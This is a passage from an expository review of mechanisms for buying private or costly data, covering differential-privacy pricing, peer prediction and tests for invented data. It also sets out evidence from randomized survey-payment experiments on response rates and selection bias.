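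This accuracy comes at the expense of the ill people. About 7,200 of them refused in the first four rounds, and each lost $2 and received nothing. Those who accepted in the last round are also worse off than if nobody had approached them. A price of $4 would fully cover their loss.

The link between illness and valuation doesn't change anyone's decision in this example. Everyone bears the loss from the decision whether they accept or refuse, so ill people accept once the price covers the $2 loss from the data. If valuations revealed nothing about illness, ill people would accept at the same price and roughly break even.

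The surveyor approaches about 98,000 people and spends about $149,000, which is a lot for a 10-point error. Ligett and Roth didn't try to keep these numbers small. They compare their surveyor with one who knows every valuation but must offer everyone the same price. Apart from a fixed amount, their surveyor spends more by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the price needed.

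### When only one answer is sensitive

Nissim and colleagues still require that nobody ends up worse off, but they restrict what people worry about. They consider cases where one answer, such as having an illness, is the sensitive one and tends to go with a higher valuation. An ill person then worries only that the result might distinguish them from a healthy person with the same or a lower valuation, and a healthy person worries only that it might distinguish them from an ill person with the same or a higher valuation.

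Suppose the analyst has a budget B of $10,000 for n = 1,000 people and uses an ε of 0.1. The mechanism accepts valuations up to B/(2εn), which is $50 here. Anyone who states $50 or less receives $10, and the analyst uses their answer. The analyst counts everyone else as healthy and pays them nothing. The published total includes noise with an average size of about 10.

An ill person with a valuation of $5,000 loses nothing, because the result is the same as if they were healthy. People with valuations below the limit lose at most $5 and receive $10. If they claimed a higher valuation, they would give up the $10, and the change in their privacy can't be worth more than that.

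This argument assumes only that the loss is at most v × ε, so the earlier objection to Ghosh and Roth's model does not apply to it.

On average, the estimate is too low by the number of ill people whose valuations are above the limit. If the limit is $50 and 30 of 100 ill people have valuations above it, the estimated total will average 70. Doubling the budget would raise the limit to $100. Halving ε would also raise it to $100 without extra money, but it would double the noise.

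Nissim and colleagues prove that no mechanism with finite payments is accurate for every set of valuations, even with the restriction on what people worry about. The analyst therefore can't solve the problem by looking at the valuations first and then choosing a budget large enough for everyone. The analyst needs to know beforehand that few people will have valuations above the limit.

The mechanism also requires that outsiders can't see whether a particular person received the $10. It doesn't suit cases where a high valuation is embarrassing whatever the person's answer.

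### Choosing a privacy level that brings people in

An analyst can attract more people by promising them more privacy instead of raising payments. Liu and Rahimian (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning*, study a platform that collects yes/no reports, such as employees' opinions of a new AI tool. The platform announces an ε, and people join only if they can tolerate a privacy loss that large. The reporting software then flips each report with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), so nobody can be sure what a given person thought.

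An analyst who wants to estimate an average faces the same choice. Suppose 1,000 people are split equally between yes and no, and the largest ε each person tolerates is spread evenly between 0 and 3. The last column shows how many unflipped answers would give the same precision.

| ε | People who join | Chance of a flipped answer | Equivalent number of unflipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 833 | 38% | 50 |
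| 1.5 | 500 | 18% | 202 |
| 2.5 | 167 | 8% | 120 |

The middle level gives the most precise estimate. If people's tolerance is linked to their answers, the analyst has another reason to choose a lower ε, because the people who stay away bias the estimate.

In Liu and Rahimian's model, people report one after another and see the earlier reports. Once one side is far enough ahead, everyone follows it and ignores their own experience, so the platform stops and makes its decision. More privacy can lead to better decisions, because when reports are noisier, people need to see a larger lead before they follow it, and the platform collects more information before stopping.

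Suppose each person's own experience is right 70% of the time. By Liu and Rahimian's formulas, if ε is just above 1.16, the platform stops once it has a lead of two reports, which takes about four reports, and it is right 70% of the time. If ε is just below 1.16, the platform needs a lead of three, which takes about eight reports, but it is right 78% of the time and more people are willing to join. With no privacy protection at all, the platform would be right 84% of the time if people still joined.

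In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) find that letting each person choose how much noise to add is very inefficient, both for people's own welfare and for the accuracy of the estimate. If a designer instead sets one privacy level for everyone and people decide only whether to join, the result is within a constant factor of the best possible.

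Liu and Rahimian assume that the decision not to join reveals nothing. But if people with something to hide tolerate less privacy loss, their absence reveals something about their data, as a refusal on the street corner does. The estimators in *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024) allow for a link between people's data and how much privacy they ask for, but they don't hide the requests, a problem the paper leaves open.

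## What if the analyst does not know the costs or cannot check the data?

Most of the mechanisms so far assume that the analyst knows how costs are distributed and can check the data on receipt. The analyst needs the distribution to calculate virtual costs, and therefore the menu, but a survey office asking about a subject for the first time doesn't have it. An analyst can check a person's weight, but no test can confirm how many drinks somebody had last month.

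### Learning the costs while buying

Chen and Zheng drop the first assumption. Their analyst knows how many people will come, n, and an upper limit on costs, C, but nothing else about costs. People arrive one at a time in random order, and the analyst handles each arrival as follows:

1. List the costs that earlier arrivals stated, and add C to the list.
2. Compute the best menu for a population with exactly these costs, using the inverse-square-root rule and a budget set for this arrival.
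3. Ask the new arrival for their cost and apply the menu.

At the end, the analyst weights each answer by 1/A, where A is the selection probability that applied when that person arrived. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though the menu changes over time. People still have no reason to lie, because each person comes only once and their menu depends only on what others stated.

The limit C is on the list because the next arrival may have a higher cost than everyone so far, and the estimate is unbiased only if that person has some chance of selling. Including C raises the offers at first. Suppose everyone's cost is 1 and C is 20. The tenth arrival faces a menu computed from nine costs of 1 and one of 20, as if a tenth of the population had a cost of 20. With a budget of 1 per person, the analyst offers 2.37 to people with a cost of 1. The offer falls to 1.44 for the hundredth arrival and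 1.14 for the thousandth.

The budget isn't the same for every arrival. For arrival number i, the analyst plans to spend

B̄ × √n/(4 × √i)

With 1,000 people and an average budget of 0.5 per person, the plan allots 1.25 to the tenth arrival, 0.40 to the hundredth and 0.125 to the last. The early menus are the least accurate, since one expensive person is a tenth of a list of ten but may be only a thousandth of the population. Chen and Zheng show that arrival i adds at most a constant times 1/(i × b) to the variance, where b is the budget for that arrival. Spending slightly more on arrival i lowers this bound at a rate proportional to 1/(i × b²). As in the inverse-square-root rule, the best plan makes this rate the same for everyone, so b is proportional to 1/√i.

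These planned amounts add up to only about half the total budget. The other half is a safety margin that lets Chen and Zheng prove that expected spending stays within the budget for any list of costs.

### What a factor of 16 means

Chen and Zheng compare their mechanism with the best menu of an analyst who knows every cost in advance, in a population with one additional person whose cost is C. If that menu has a worst-case variance of V* and buys from the additional person with probability A*, the worst-case variance without knowing the costs is at most

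16 × ((1 + 1/n)² × V* + 1/n + 1/(n × √n × A*))

A variance 16 times as large means a standard deviation four times as large. To get back to the original variance at the same budget per person, the analyst would need 16 times as many people, and therefore 16 times as much money.

In the running example, where costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the budget is 0.5 per person, the smaller terms matter too. With 1,000 people, an analyst who knows the costs has a worst-case standard deviation of 0.054. For an analyst who doesn't know them, the bound on that standard deviation is 0.26, which is of little use for estimating a share between 0 and 1. It takes about 22,000 people to bring the bound down to 0.054.

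The bound holds even for the worst list of costs, so the mechanism should usually do better. Suppose the analyst learns the costs quickly and almost all the menus are close to the best ones for their budgets. The average of 1/A is then 8/3 times what it would be with known costs and even spending. Holding back half the budget contributes a factor of 2, and spending more on early arrivals contributes a factor of 4/3. The worst-case variance in the example is about 9.4/n instead of 2.9/n, so the analyst would need roughly three times as many people, rather than 22 times.

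Chen and Zheng also adapt the method to confidence intervals, with a cut-off for people with high costs. The interval's expected length is then at most about 25 times the benchmark, plus smaller terms. They don't know whether either factor is the best possible.

### Why not ask for costs first?

Chen and Zheng point out that people have no reason to tell the truth in a pilot that asks for their costs without buying anything, because their answers don't affect what they receive. Someone who wants higher prices for friends who will take part later could name any figure. Designing one good menu from such a pilot might be cheaper, but the menu would depend on these unreliable answers.

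The analyst could give people a reason to be honest by sometimes buying their data at a randomly drawn price, but the pilot would then cost money, as the early arrivals do in the online mechanism.

Even honest answers from a pilot might not be enough, because virtual costs depend on the gaps between neighbouring costs, which a small sample measures poorly. Chen and Zheng could prove their guarantee because each menu differs by only one cost from the menu the analyst would choose after seeing the new arrival's cost. They leave open how well a pilot would perform.

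### Buying data to train a model

In *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015), Abernethy, Chen and colleagues study an analyst who wants a prediction rule instead of an average, such as a drug company that wants to predict a disease from medical records. Patients arrive one at a time, each with a record and a private cost between 0 and 1. They can't invent records, but the cost may depend on the record in any way.

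The analyst posts a price for every possible record before the patient arrives, and the patient sells if the price covers their cost. A hospital could act as go-between, so that the analyst sees the record only after a sale. After each purchase, the analyst updates the prediction rule and then the prices, offering more for the records that would improve the rule most. The analyst draws the prices at random and weights each purchase by the inverse of its probability, as in the estimate of an average.

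With an expected budget of B, the error of the final rule exceeds that of the best rule in its class by at most a constant times

√(γ/B)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how expensive the useful data is. Halving the excess error therefore takes four times the money. The standard deviation of an estimated average responds to the budget in the same way while the budget is small.

γ can be replaced by the square root of the average cost, but it may be much smaller. If the expensive patients are mostly those whose disease the rule already predicts well, the analyst can learn cheaply although the average cost is high. The analyst needs a rough estimate of γ or of the average cost beforehand, but not the distribution of costs. Abernethy and colleagues prove how the error shrinks with the budget, but they don't look for the best possible prices as Chen and Zheng do.

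### Scoring an answer against other people's answers

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, drop the assumption that the analyst can check the data. Their analyst wants to know what share of a population would truthfully answer yes to a sensitive question, such as whether they have AIDS. People may lie or decline to take part, and a flat payment would give them no reason to be honest.

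The solution builds on peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. This method pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. It works because people can infer something about others from their own situation. Suppose nobody knows the share of people with the illness, and every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Someone who has the illness should expect two thirds of the others to have it, and someone who doesn't should expect one third.

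The analyst treats each answer as a forecast, so a yes counts as a forecast of two thirds and a no as a forecast of one third. A standard formula, the Brier score, gives a forecast q an average score of

1 − 2 × (p − 2pq + q²)

where p is the actual share of yes answers. The score is highest at q = p, and a wrong forecast loses 2(p − q)². The analyst shifts and rescales this score so that an honest answer earns at least an amount β on average and a lie earns nothing or less. In the example, if up to 5% of people may stay away, the payments are

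- for a yes: β × (4.29s − 1.64)
- for a no: β × (2.64 − 4.29s)

where s is the share of yes answers among the other people, with some random noise added to protect their privacy.

| True answer | Expected share of yes among others | Payment for saying yes | Payment for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 1.21β | −0.21β |
| No | 1/3 | −0.21β | 1.21β |

The analyst records a "no" for each person who stays away, which lowers s a little. The rescaling accounts for this, so people who answer honestly still earn at least β.

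### How the payment sets the threshold

A person with cost c loses at most c × ε by taking part, where ε is again the level of differential privacy. The analyst never asks for c. Instead, the analyst chooses a threshold τ and sets

β = ε × τ

Anyone whose cost is below τ expects to earn at least ε × τ and loses less than that, so they join and tell the truth if the others below τ do the same. Ghosh and colleagues make no assumption about what people with costs above τ do.

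For example, suppose a survey covers 10,000 people, ε is 0.01, and at least 95% of people have costs below $200. The analyst sets β to $2 and pays out about $22,000. The estimate is within about 9 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Up to 5 of these points allow for people with costs above the threshold τ, and the rest allow for the noise. To set τ, the analyst needs only a rough upper limit on most people's costs. People's costs may be linked to their answers, but people must not be able to learn anything about others from their own costs beyond what their own answers reveal.

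With 20,000 people instead of 10,000, the analyst could halve ε and keep the same noise relative to the population. This would also halve β, so total payments wouldn't rise. If we make the stricter assumption that people lose little privacy from results that barely change what others believe about them, total payments would fall. The average loss is then at most 4cε², so β could be 8 cents instead of $2 in the survey of 10,000.

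The mechanism avoids the earlier impossibility result by not asking for costs and not promising to compensate everyone. It also requires each person's payment to be hidden from any outsider who wants to know that person's answer, though the outsider may see the estimate and all the other payments.

The share of people who stay away must be less than half the difference between the two forecasts. In the example, almost 17% can stay away. If having the illness raised a person's forecast by only 2 percentage points, more than 99% would have to join, and the analyst would need a threshold above nearly everyone's cost.

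The analyst also has to know what people expect. Suppose the payments above assume forecasts of two thirds and one third, but the illness is known to be rare and people who have it expect only 20% of others to have it. They would lose 0.79β on average by saying yes and earn 1.79β by saying no, so everybody would say no.

### Other equilibria

Honesty is best only if others are honest. If everyone in the example says yes whatever the truth, s is 1 and each person earns 2.64β, while someone who said no would lose 1.64β. Everyone saying yes is therefore also an equilibrium. It pays more than twice as much as honesty, but the analyst learns nothing. The same holds if everyone says no. Everyone lying is an equilibrium too. It pays as much as honesty and turns a true share of 30% into an estimate of 70%.

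Ghosh and colleagues argue that people who can't coordinate are likely to report truthfully, because it is the obvious choice. They are less confident about groups that can collude, since another equilibrium may also give people more privacy. They leave open how to rule out these other equilibria.

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea from single answers to whole datasets. They pay each provider more when their dataset and the others' point to the same underlying facts. If each dataset were one yes/no answer in the example above, the measure of agreement would be 4/3 for two matching answers and 2/3 for two different ones. Altering a dataset cannot strengthen its average relationship with the others' data, so lying never raises a provider's average payment, though some alterations may leave it unchanged. The providers already have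 their data and have no private costs, so they don't need to be persuaded to join.

### Invented datasets

Paying by the number of data points also gives people a reason to invent them. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023), people share data, without payment, to estimate an average they all want to know. Each participant receives the others' data, but the mechanism adds noise to part of it. The more a participant's data differs from the others', the more noise it adds. Inventing data therefore makes the data a participant receives less accurate. In the honest equilibrium, the participants' combined errors and costs are at most twice the lowest possible total.

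In a market, payments can serve the same purpose. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a broker who pays contributors to collect data from a normal distribution and then sells it. Ideally, the cheapest contributor would collect all the data, but then the broker couldn't tell whether it was real. The broker therefore asks the second-cheapest contributor for a single data point and reduces both payments according to the squared difference between the two contributors' averages.

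Suppose the cheapest contributor should collect 99 points at $1 each. If they collect k points and fill in any others without changing the average, they spend k dollars and the broker deducts an average of 99²/k dollars for the error in their data. The total is $246 for 50 points, $198 for 99 and $215 for 150, so the contributor does best to collect exactly 99. Inventing all the data is worse, because the invented average could be any distance from the truth. The broker raises the payment by the deduction an honest contributor should expect, so honest contributors don't lose on average.

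However, a single data point is a very noisy check. In this example, the deduction averages $9,900 with a standard deviation of about $14,000, for work that costs $99. Contributors would sometimes owe the broker thousands of dollars. If two contributors each had a cost of $1 and collected 50 points, the standard deviation would be about $140.

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no mechanism can make honest collection the best choice whatever others do, because a contributor can invent data for free when nobody else collects any. They also prove that no mechanism with an honest equilibrium can create more value than theirs, which loses only the difference between the two lowest costs per data point. They assume that the broker knows every contributor's cost, and leave the combination of private costs and invented data for future work.

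### A test for data of any kind

Comparing averages works for a normal distribution but can fail for other data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead. To score a contributor, the mechanism picks a random data point from the others and works out what share of the others' remaining data lies below it. It then predicts this share from the contributor's data and charges the contributor the squared error. Real data gives the best prediction, and more real data improves it. For text or images, a neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, and the mechanism scores each number separately.

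If everyone agrees beforehand on how likely different distributions are, honesty is an exact equilibrium. A simpler version doesn't require this agreement, and the most a contributor can gain by cheating in it shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

In one experiment, each contributor had 500 questions from a collection about encyclopedia articles. One contributor added 500 more that a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, had written from the real ones. This raised the average penalty from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 questions, it rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Standard statistical tests also penalised the invented text, so this experiment doesn't show an advantage for the new test. But in a simulation with yes/no data, every standard test, including the comparison of averages, rewarded at least one of the two kinds of invented data, while the new test penalised both. Newer models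 would write more convincing questions, but the equilibrium results don't depend on how the contributor makes the fakes.

Clinton and colleagues also leave out private costs, assuming that contributors already have their data or can collect it at a known cost.

The marketplace and the test both assume that all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. In the weight survey, people who ask for more money may be heavier. An honest heavy person's data would then differ from the rest, as a cheat's does, and that person would receive less money although the analyst needs their data most.

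### Sellers who exaggerate their quality

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) keeps costs private and makes the quality of each seller's data private too. All sellers measure the same quantity, but some do so more precisely. The variance V of a single measurement describes a seller's quality, and a lower V is better. The analyst buys from one seller and wants to minimise the payment plus a chosen weight times the squared error.

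Each seller states a price per measurement and a value of V, and the seller with the lowest product of the two wins. The winner's payment depends on the runner-up's product, so when the analyst knows V, no seller gains by misstating their cost.

Suppose the weight on squared error is 10,000. One seller has a cost of $1 and a V of 4, and another has a cost of $3 and a V of 3. Cost times V is 4 for the first seller and 9 for the second, so the first seller wins. The analyst buys 133 measurements for $2.25 each, or $300 in total. If V is secret, the winner can claim a V of 2. The total payment is still $300, but the analyst now asks for only 67 measurements, so the seller's profit rises from $167 to $233 and the squared error doubles.

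The analyst can estimate V from the delivered data and pay nothing if the estimate is above the claim. A seller with a V of 4 who claimed 2 would pass this test less than one time in a thousand if the measurements follow a normal distribution. But an honest seller would fail it nearly half the time, because the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, so the analyst should allow a margin for error.

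Sellers do nearly as well as possible by reporting a V slightly worse than the truth and a price slightly above their cost. Both distortions disappear as the analyst buys more data. The analyst's remaining loss comes from paying the runner-up's terms. In the example, this makes the sum of payment and weighted error 50% higher than if the analyst knew everything.

The test catches sellers who exaggerate the quality of real measurements, but a seller who invented 67 closely clustered measurements would pass, because the estimated V would be low.

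## What do experiments with real payments show about who responds?

If people join whenever their cost is below a threshold, each increase in the payment should bring in the people with the next-highest costs. To check this, researchers have to vary payments at random and know something about the people who stay away. Few surveys allow either. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed recent surveys by economists in leading journals. When economists collected their own data, on average half the people they invited didn't respond. About half of these surveys offered a reward, but hardly any varied it at random.

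### Five payment levels in Norway

Dutz and colleagues analysed a survey that met both conditions. In April 2020, a month after Norway went into lockdown, the national statistics office invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to answer questions about their work, 92% of them online. Those in the online group who completed the survey could win a prepaid card worth $110, and the office set each person's chance of winning at random.

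| Chance of winning $110 | Average value | Share who responded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 45.7% |
| 1% | $1.10 | 47.5% |
| 5% | $5.50 | 47.6% |
| 7% | $7.70 | 51.7% |
| 10% | $11.00 | 51.6% |

More people responded when the payment was higher, as the theory predicts. The response rate rose in two steps instead of steadily, but each of the top two groups had only about 700 people, so the steps could be due to chance. Dutz and colleagues combine the top two groups into one high-payment group.

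The office could link everyone it invited, including those who didn't respond, to tax and employment records. Before the lockdown, the population earned $3,096 a month on average. Respondents earned $570 more than this in the unpaid group and $930 more in the high-payment group, so the higher response rate came with a larger bias. After the lockdown, 58% of respondents in the high-payment group had a job, about 8 points above the true share. The true share before the lockdown was 57%, so an analyst who compared the two figures would conclude that hardly any jobs had been lost, although employment had fallen by 7 points.

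Because the payments were random, Dutz and colleagues could also work out the average for the people whom the high payment brought in. Let r₀ and m₀ be the response rate and the average among respondents without payment, and r₁ and m₁ the same figures with the high payment. If everyone who would respond for nothing would also respond for money, then

average of those brought in = (r₁ × m₁ − r₀ × m₀)/(r₁ − r₀)

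| Group | Share of people | Average monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Respond without payment | 46% | $3,666 |
| Respond only for the high payment | 6% | $6,806 |
| Don't respond even then | 48% | about $2,100 |

The last figure is calculated so that the three groups average $3,096. The first two rows fit the theory, because people who earn more probably value their time more and so have a higher cost of responding. But the people who still stayed away earned the least, whereas the theory implies that they had the highest costs and so probably the highest earnings.

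The estimate for the middle group is rough. Its standard error is $1,740, and the same formula gives an impossible 102% for the share who had a job. The difference in the lockdown's effect is clearer. About 32% of the middle group became furloughed or unemployed, compared with 3% of those who responded without payment.

### What the corrections achieved

Dutz and colleagues first applied the usual remedy of weighting respondents to match the population in age, sex, immigration status and years of schooling. This often made the bias worse. The true share of people who lost their jobs was 9.1%. In the high-payment group, the unweighted survey overstated it by 2.1 percentage points, and weighting raised the error to 4.6 points. Weighting by features of people's municipalities changed little, and machine-learning methods did no better. People who responded only for the high payment didn't differ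 significantly from the unpaid respondents in age, sex, immigration status or schooling, so weights based on these traits could do little to separate the two groups.

Other corrections allow for differences that the analyst can't observe. The most cautious one assumes nothing about how the missing people would have answered. It put the share of people with a job before the lockdown between 30% and 83%, and using the random payments narrowed this only to 34–83%. Both ranges contain the true share, 57%, but are too wide to be useful.

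To get a narrower range, analysts usually place everyone on a single scale of reluctance and assume that the data changes along it in a regular way. In Norway, this assumption produced estimates far from the truth. If earnings rise steadily with reluctance, average monthly earnings are between $5,813 and $8,463. Assuming that employment changes linearly with reluctance gives an employment rate of 77%, and Heckman's selection model, a standard correction from the 1970s that assumes a particular curve, gives 83%. The uncorrected rate among unpaid respondents, 63%, was closer to the truth than either.

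### People who declined and people who never saw the invitation

Dutz and colleagues suspected that a single scale mixes two kinds of nonrespondents: people who saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, and people who never saw it and so could not have been persuaded by any payment.

The office sent a reminder on 27 April. Among people who didn't need a payment to respond, those who responded before the reminder earned $3,746 a month and those who responded only after it earned $3,244. People who responded before the reminder, but only because of the high payment, earned $6,766. Payments and the reminder both raised the response rate, but payments brought in higher earners and the reminder brought in lower earners.

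Dutz and colleagues assume that a person responds if they have seen the invitation and their resistance is below a level that rises with the payment. A single threshold can't describe who responds, because people who never saw the invitation come last on a single scale of reluctance, however willing they would have been to respond. Earnings therefore rise along that scale and then drop.

The survey doesn't show how many people never saw the invitation. On the advice of survey staff at the statistics office, Dutz and colleagues assume 40%, and their results change little if the figure is 32% or 48%. Of every 100 people offered the high payment, 48 didn't respond. If the 40% assumption is right, 40 of those 48 never saw the offer, so even a much larger payment could have brought in only the other 8.

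With two conditions, the estimated ranges contain the true value for five of the six outcomes, assuming that seeing the invitation is unrelated to resistance and that earnings and employment rise or fall steadily along each scale. With one condition and a similar assumption, they contain it for none. Adding a straight-line assumption makes the ranges much narrower, but it puts average earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376, which is further from the true $3,096 than the high-payment group's uncorrected average of $4,026.

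The reminder alone can also be used to correct the estimate. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes extrapolating from the difference between early and late respondents to the people who never respond, without random payments. In the unpaid Norwegian group, about 38% responded early and 7% late, and the late respondents earned $502 less than the early ones. If we assume that the rest earned another $502 less, the population average comes to about $3,160, only 2% above the truth. The estimate is this close partly by luck, since its standard error is about $300. The method also relies on the missing people being mostly like late respondents, and it would fail if most of them had seen the invitation and declined.

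### Larger payments in Chicago

Payments can also reduce bias. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that sent blood-test kits to 882 random addresses in Chicago to look for COVID-19 antibodies. The researchers randomly offered each household $0, $100 or $500 for returning a sample.

| | $0 | $100 | $500 | All invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
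| Share who responded | 6.1% | 16.8% | 29.1% | |
| Share who responded, mostly White neighbourhoods | 8.9% | 25.9% | 30.0% | |
| Share who responded, mostly non-White neighbourhoods | 4.4% | 11.3% | 28.7% | |
| Average non-White share of respondents' neighbourhoods | 48.6% | 49.1% | 62.3% | 63.5% |

The $100 payment widened the gap in response rates between the two kinds of neighbourhood from 4.5 to 14.6 points, and the $500 payment almost closed it. The pattern was similar for poor and better-off neighbourhoods.

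Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Selection bias in voluntary random testing*, compare households' neighbourhoods on a ten-point index of COVID-19 risk. The average was 5.3 for everyone invited, 3.9 for households that responded when offered $0 or $100, and 5.2 for those that responded when offered $500. As in Norway, the two ways of raising the response rate had opposite effects on who responded. Payments brought in households from riskier neighbourhoods, and a reminder postcard brought in households from safer ones. Heckman's model was wrong again, estimating an average of 7.2 instead of 5.3.

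The two studies probably got different results because different people were reluctant to take part. In Chicago, the reluctant households came from neighbourhoods that were missing from the sample, so paying them reduced the bias. In Norway, the reluctant people had high earnings, and high earners were already over-represented. The payments were also much larger in Chicago, at $500, than in Norway, where they averaged at most $11.

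The Chicago figures allow a comparison between offering a low price to everyone and a high price to a random few. Suppose an analyst has $16,800 and a list of 1,000 households. Offering $100 to all 1,000 would bring in 168 samples, while offering $500 to a random 115 would bring in about 33. The first plan would underestimate the risk index by at least 1.2 points. The second would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and little visible bias, so its typical error would be less than half as large, with a fifth of the data. However, the evidence for $500 is thin, because only 39 households returned a sample at that price and their average could easily be half a point off.

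### Reading costs off the response rates

Offering people random payments reveals how costs are distributed, which an analyst needs to know to design a menu. If everyone sees the offer and joining costs nothing in itself, the share who respond at a payment is the share whose cost is at most that payment. In Chicago, 6.1% of households would take part without payment, another 10.7% have a cost of up to $100, and 12.3% have a cost between $100 and $500.

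The remaining 71% either have a cost above $500 or never looked at the package, and response rates can't separate the two. If half of all households never looked, the share with a cost of at most $500 would be 58% among those who did. But the virtual costs would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio of one group's size to another's, and a missing half changes all the groups equally. If we round each household's cost up to the next payment that the researchers offered, the virtual costs are

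for a cost of $100: 100 + 100 × 6.1/10.7 = $157

for a cost of $500: 500 + 400 × 16.8/12.3 = $1,046

By the inverse-square-root rule, the analyst should buy about 2.6 times as often from the $100 group as from the $500 group. This holds only if households with high and low costs are equally likely to miss the offer. Dutz and colleagues tested a similar assumption in the Norwegian data and couldn't reject it. The analyst would still know nothing about costs above $500, and an unbiased estimate needs an offer that households with those costs accept too.

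### Detecting bias without any records

Most analysts have no records for people who don't respond, but they can still use random payments to test for bias. Random assignment gives the groups the same true average, so if respondents' averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one group of respondents is unrepresentative. In Norway, 7.5% of unpaid respondents and 10.4% of those in the high-payment group had applied for unemployment benefits. Payments could also create a difference by changing people's answers, but 98% of answers to this question matched the official records, and that share hardly varied with the payment.

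Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse*, applied the same reasoning to Switzerland's 2011 election study, which also assigned payments at random. The payments raised the response rate substantially, and the people they brought in had more nationalist opinions than those who would have responded anyway. Weighting the sample to match the population didn't remove the difference. Without records of everyone's opinions, though, the comparison can't show which group's opinions were closer to those of the Swiss public.

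The test can also miss a bias. If the Chicago researchers had offered only $0 and $100, they would have found that respondents came from neighbourhoods that were 48.6% and 49.1% non-White, respectively. These shares are almost the same, but both are about 14 points too low.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, emailed 131,672 professors at American universities, and 3.3% completed the survey. They randomly offered professors entry to a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both or neither, and sent up to two reminders. The completion rate was about 1.9% with no reward and no reminder, and about 4.5% with both rewards and both reminders. Most of the increase came from the reminders.

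*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used this variation to test for selection and found little evidence of bias. Respondents also resembled other professors in grant funding and publications. But the test uses Heckman's approach, which assumes that payments and reminders move people along the same scale of willingness to respond. If the two brought in opposite kinds of people, as they did in Norway and Chicago, their effects could partly cancel and hide a bias. More than 95% of the professors did not respond even with every reward and reminder.

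### What people ask for their Facebook data

People who answer a survey give up mostly time. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 American Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to share five kinds of personal data with the researchers and advertisers. Each person went through a list of prices and then typed an exact figure. There was a 2% chance that the researchers would carry out one of the person's answers, by drawing a random price of up to $95 and buying the data if that price was at least the stated figure. This is close to the third form of Roth and Schoenebeck's mechanism, so people with a cost in that range did best by answering honestly.

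People wanted an average of $65 for their friends list and $42 for their survey answers, with every figure above $100 counted as $100. About 32% wouldn't share their friends list at any price, compared with 7% for the survey answers.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain also varied how they asked. Stated costs were 22% lower when "yes" was already ticked next to every price than when "no" was. They were 37% lower when the list ran from $0 to $50 than when it ran from $50 to $100, although neither list restricted the figure people could type or changed the prices the researchers might pay. The lower list also raised the share of answers refusing any price from 15.5% to 21.2%.

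People who asked for less money for their data were younger, poorer and less educated, and clicked on more adverts. They were also more easily swayed by how the researchers asked. The design that brings in the most data, with low prices and "yes" already ticked, can therefore make the sample less representative, especially when the analyst pays little. Typically, switching to the least biased design at the same price reduced the bias by nearly 5% for every 1% of data lost. The two designs became more alike as the price rose.

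Bias here means the difference in traits such as income, age and education between sellers and everyone in the experiment. Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment shows who sells their Facebook data, but not how wrong an estimate based on that data would be, because they didn't compare the data of people who sold with that of people who refused. In an earlier experiment by Lin, *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, two corrections for this kind of selection effectively reduced the bias.

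In the theory, people know their cost before they see the menu. But a menu is also a list of prices, and seeing it may change the costs the analyst used to design it. Suppose an analyst measures costs with a low price list, finds them spread evenly between 1 and 2, and offers everyone a price of 2. If the measurement made people state costs 37% below those they act on, the latter run from about 1.6 to 3.2, and only about a quarter of people accept.

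### Parts of the theory without a test

None of these experiments offered people a menu of selection probabilities. In Norway, the office varied the chance of being paid, but everyone who responded gave up their data whether or not they won. Lin and Strulov-Shlain told everyone the same probability, 2%. So the experiments don't show whether people pick the offer meant for them, or how precise the inverse-probability estimator would be if they did.

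Some people may not have stated the lowest price they would accept for their data. Before the real questions, Lin and Strulov-Shlain had everyone practise by selling an imaginary gift card worth $14.50, and corrected those who named another figure. People who had asked for more than the card was worth also asked for more for their data than other participants did. They may have been bargaining, although they could gain nothing from it under the rules.

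The experiments also leave open whether people join because they expect others to, since none varied how many others had joined. In the Facebook study, people who believed that Facebook and the public already had a piece of their data asked for less to share it with advertisers, which is some indirect evidence for the leakage argument. But the researchers didn't vary these beliefs at random, so people who care little about privacy may just be more likely to assume that their data is already out there.
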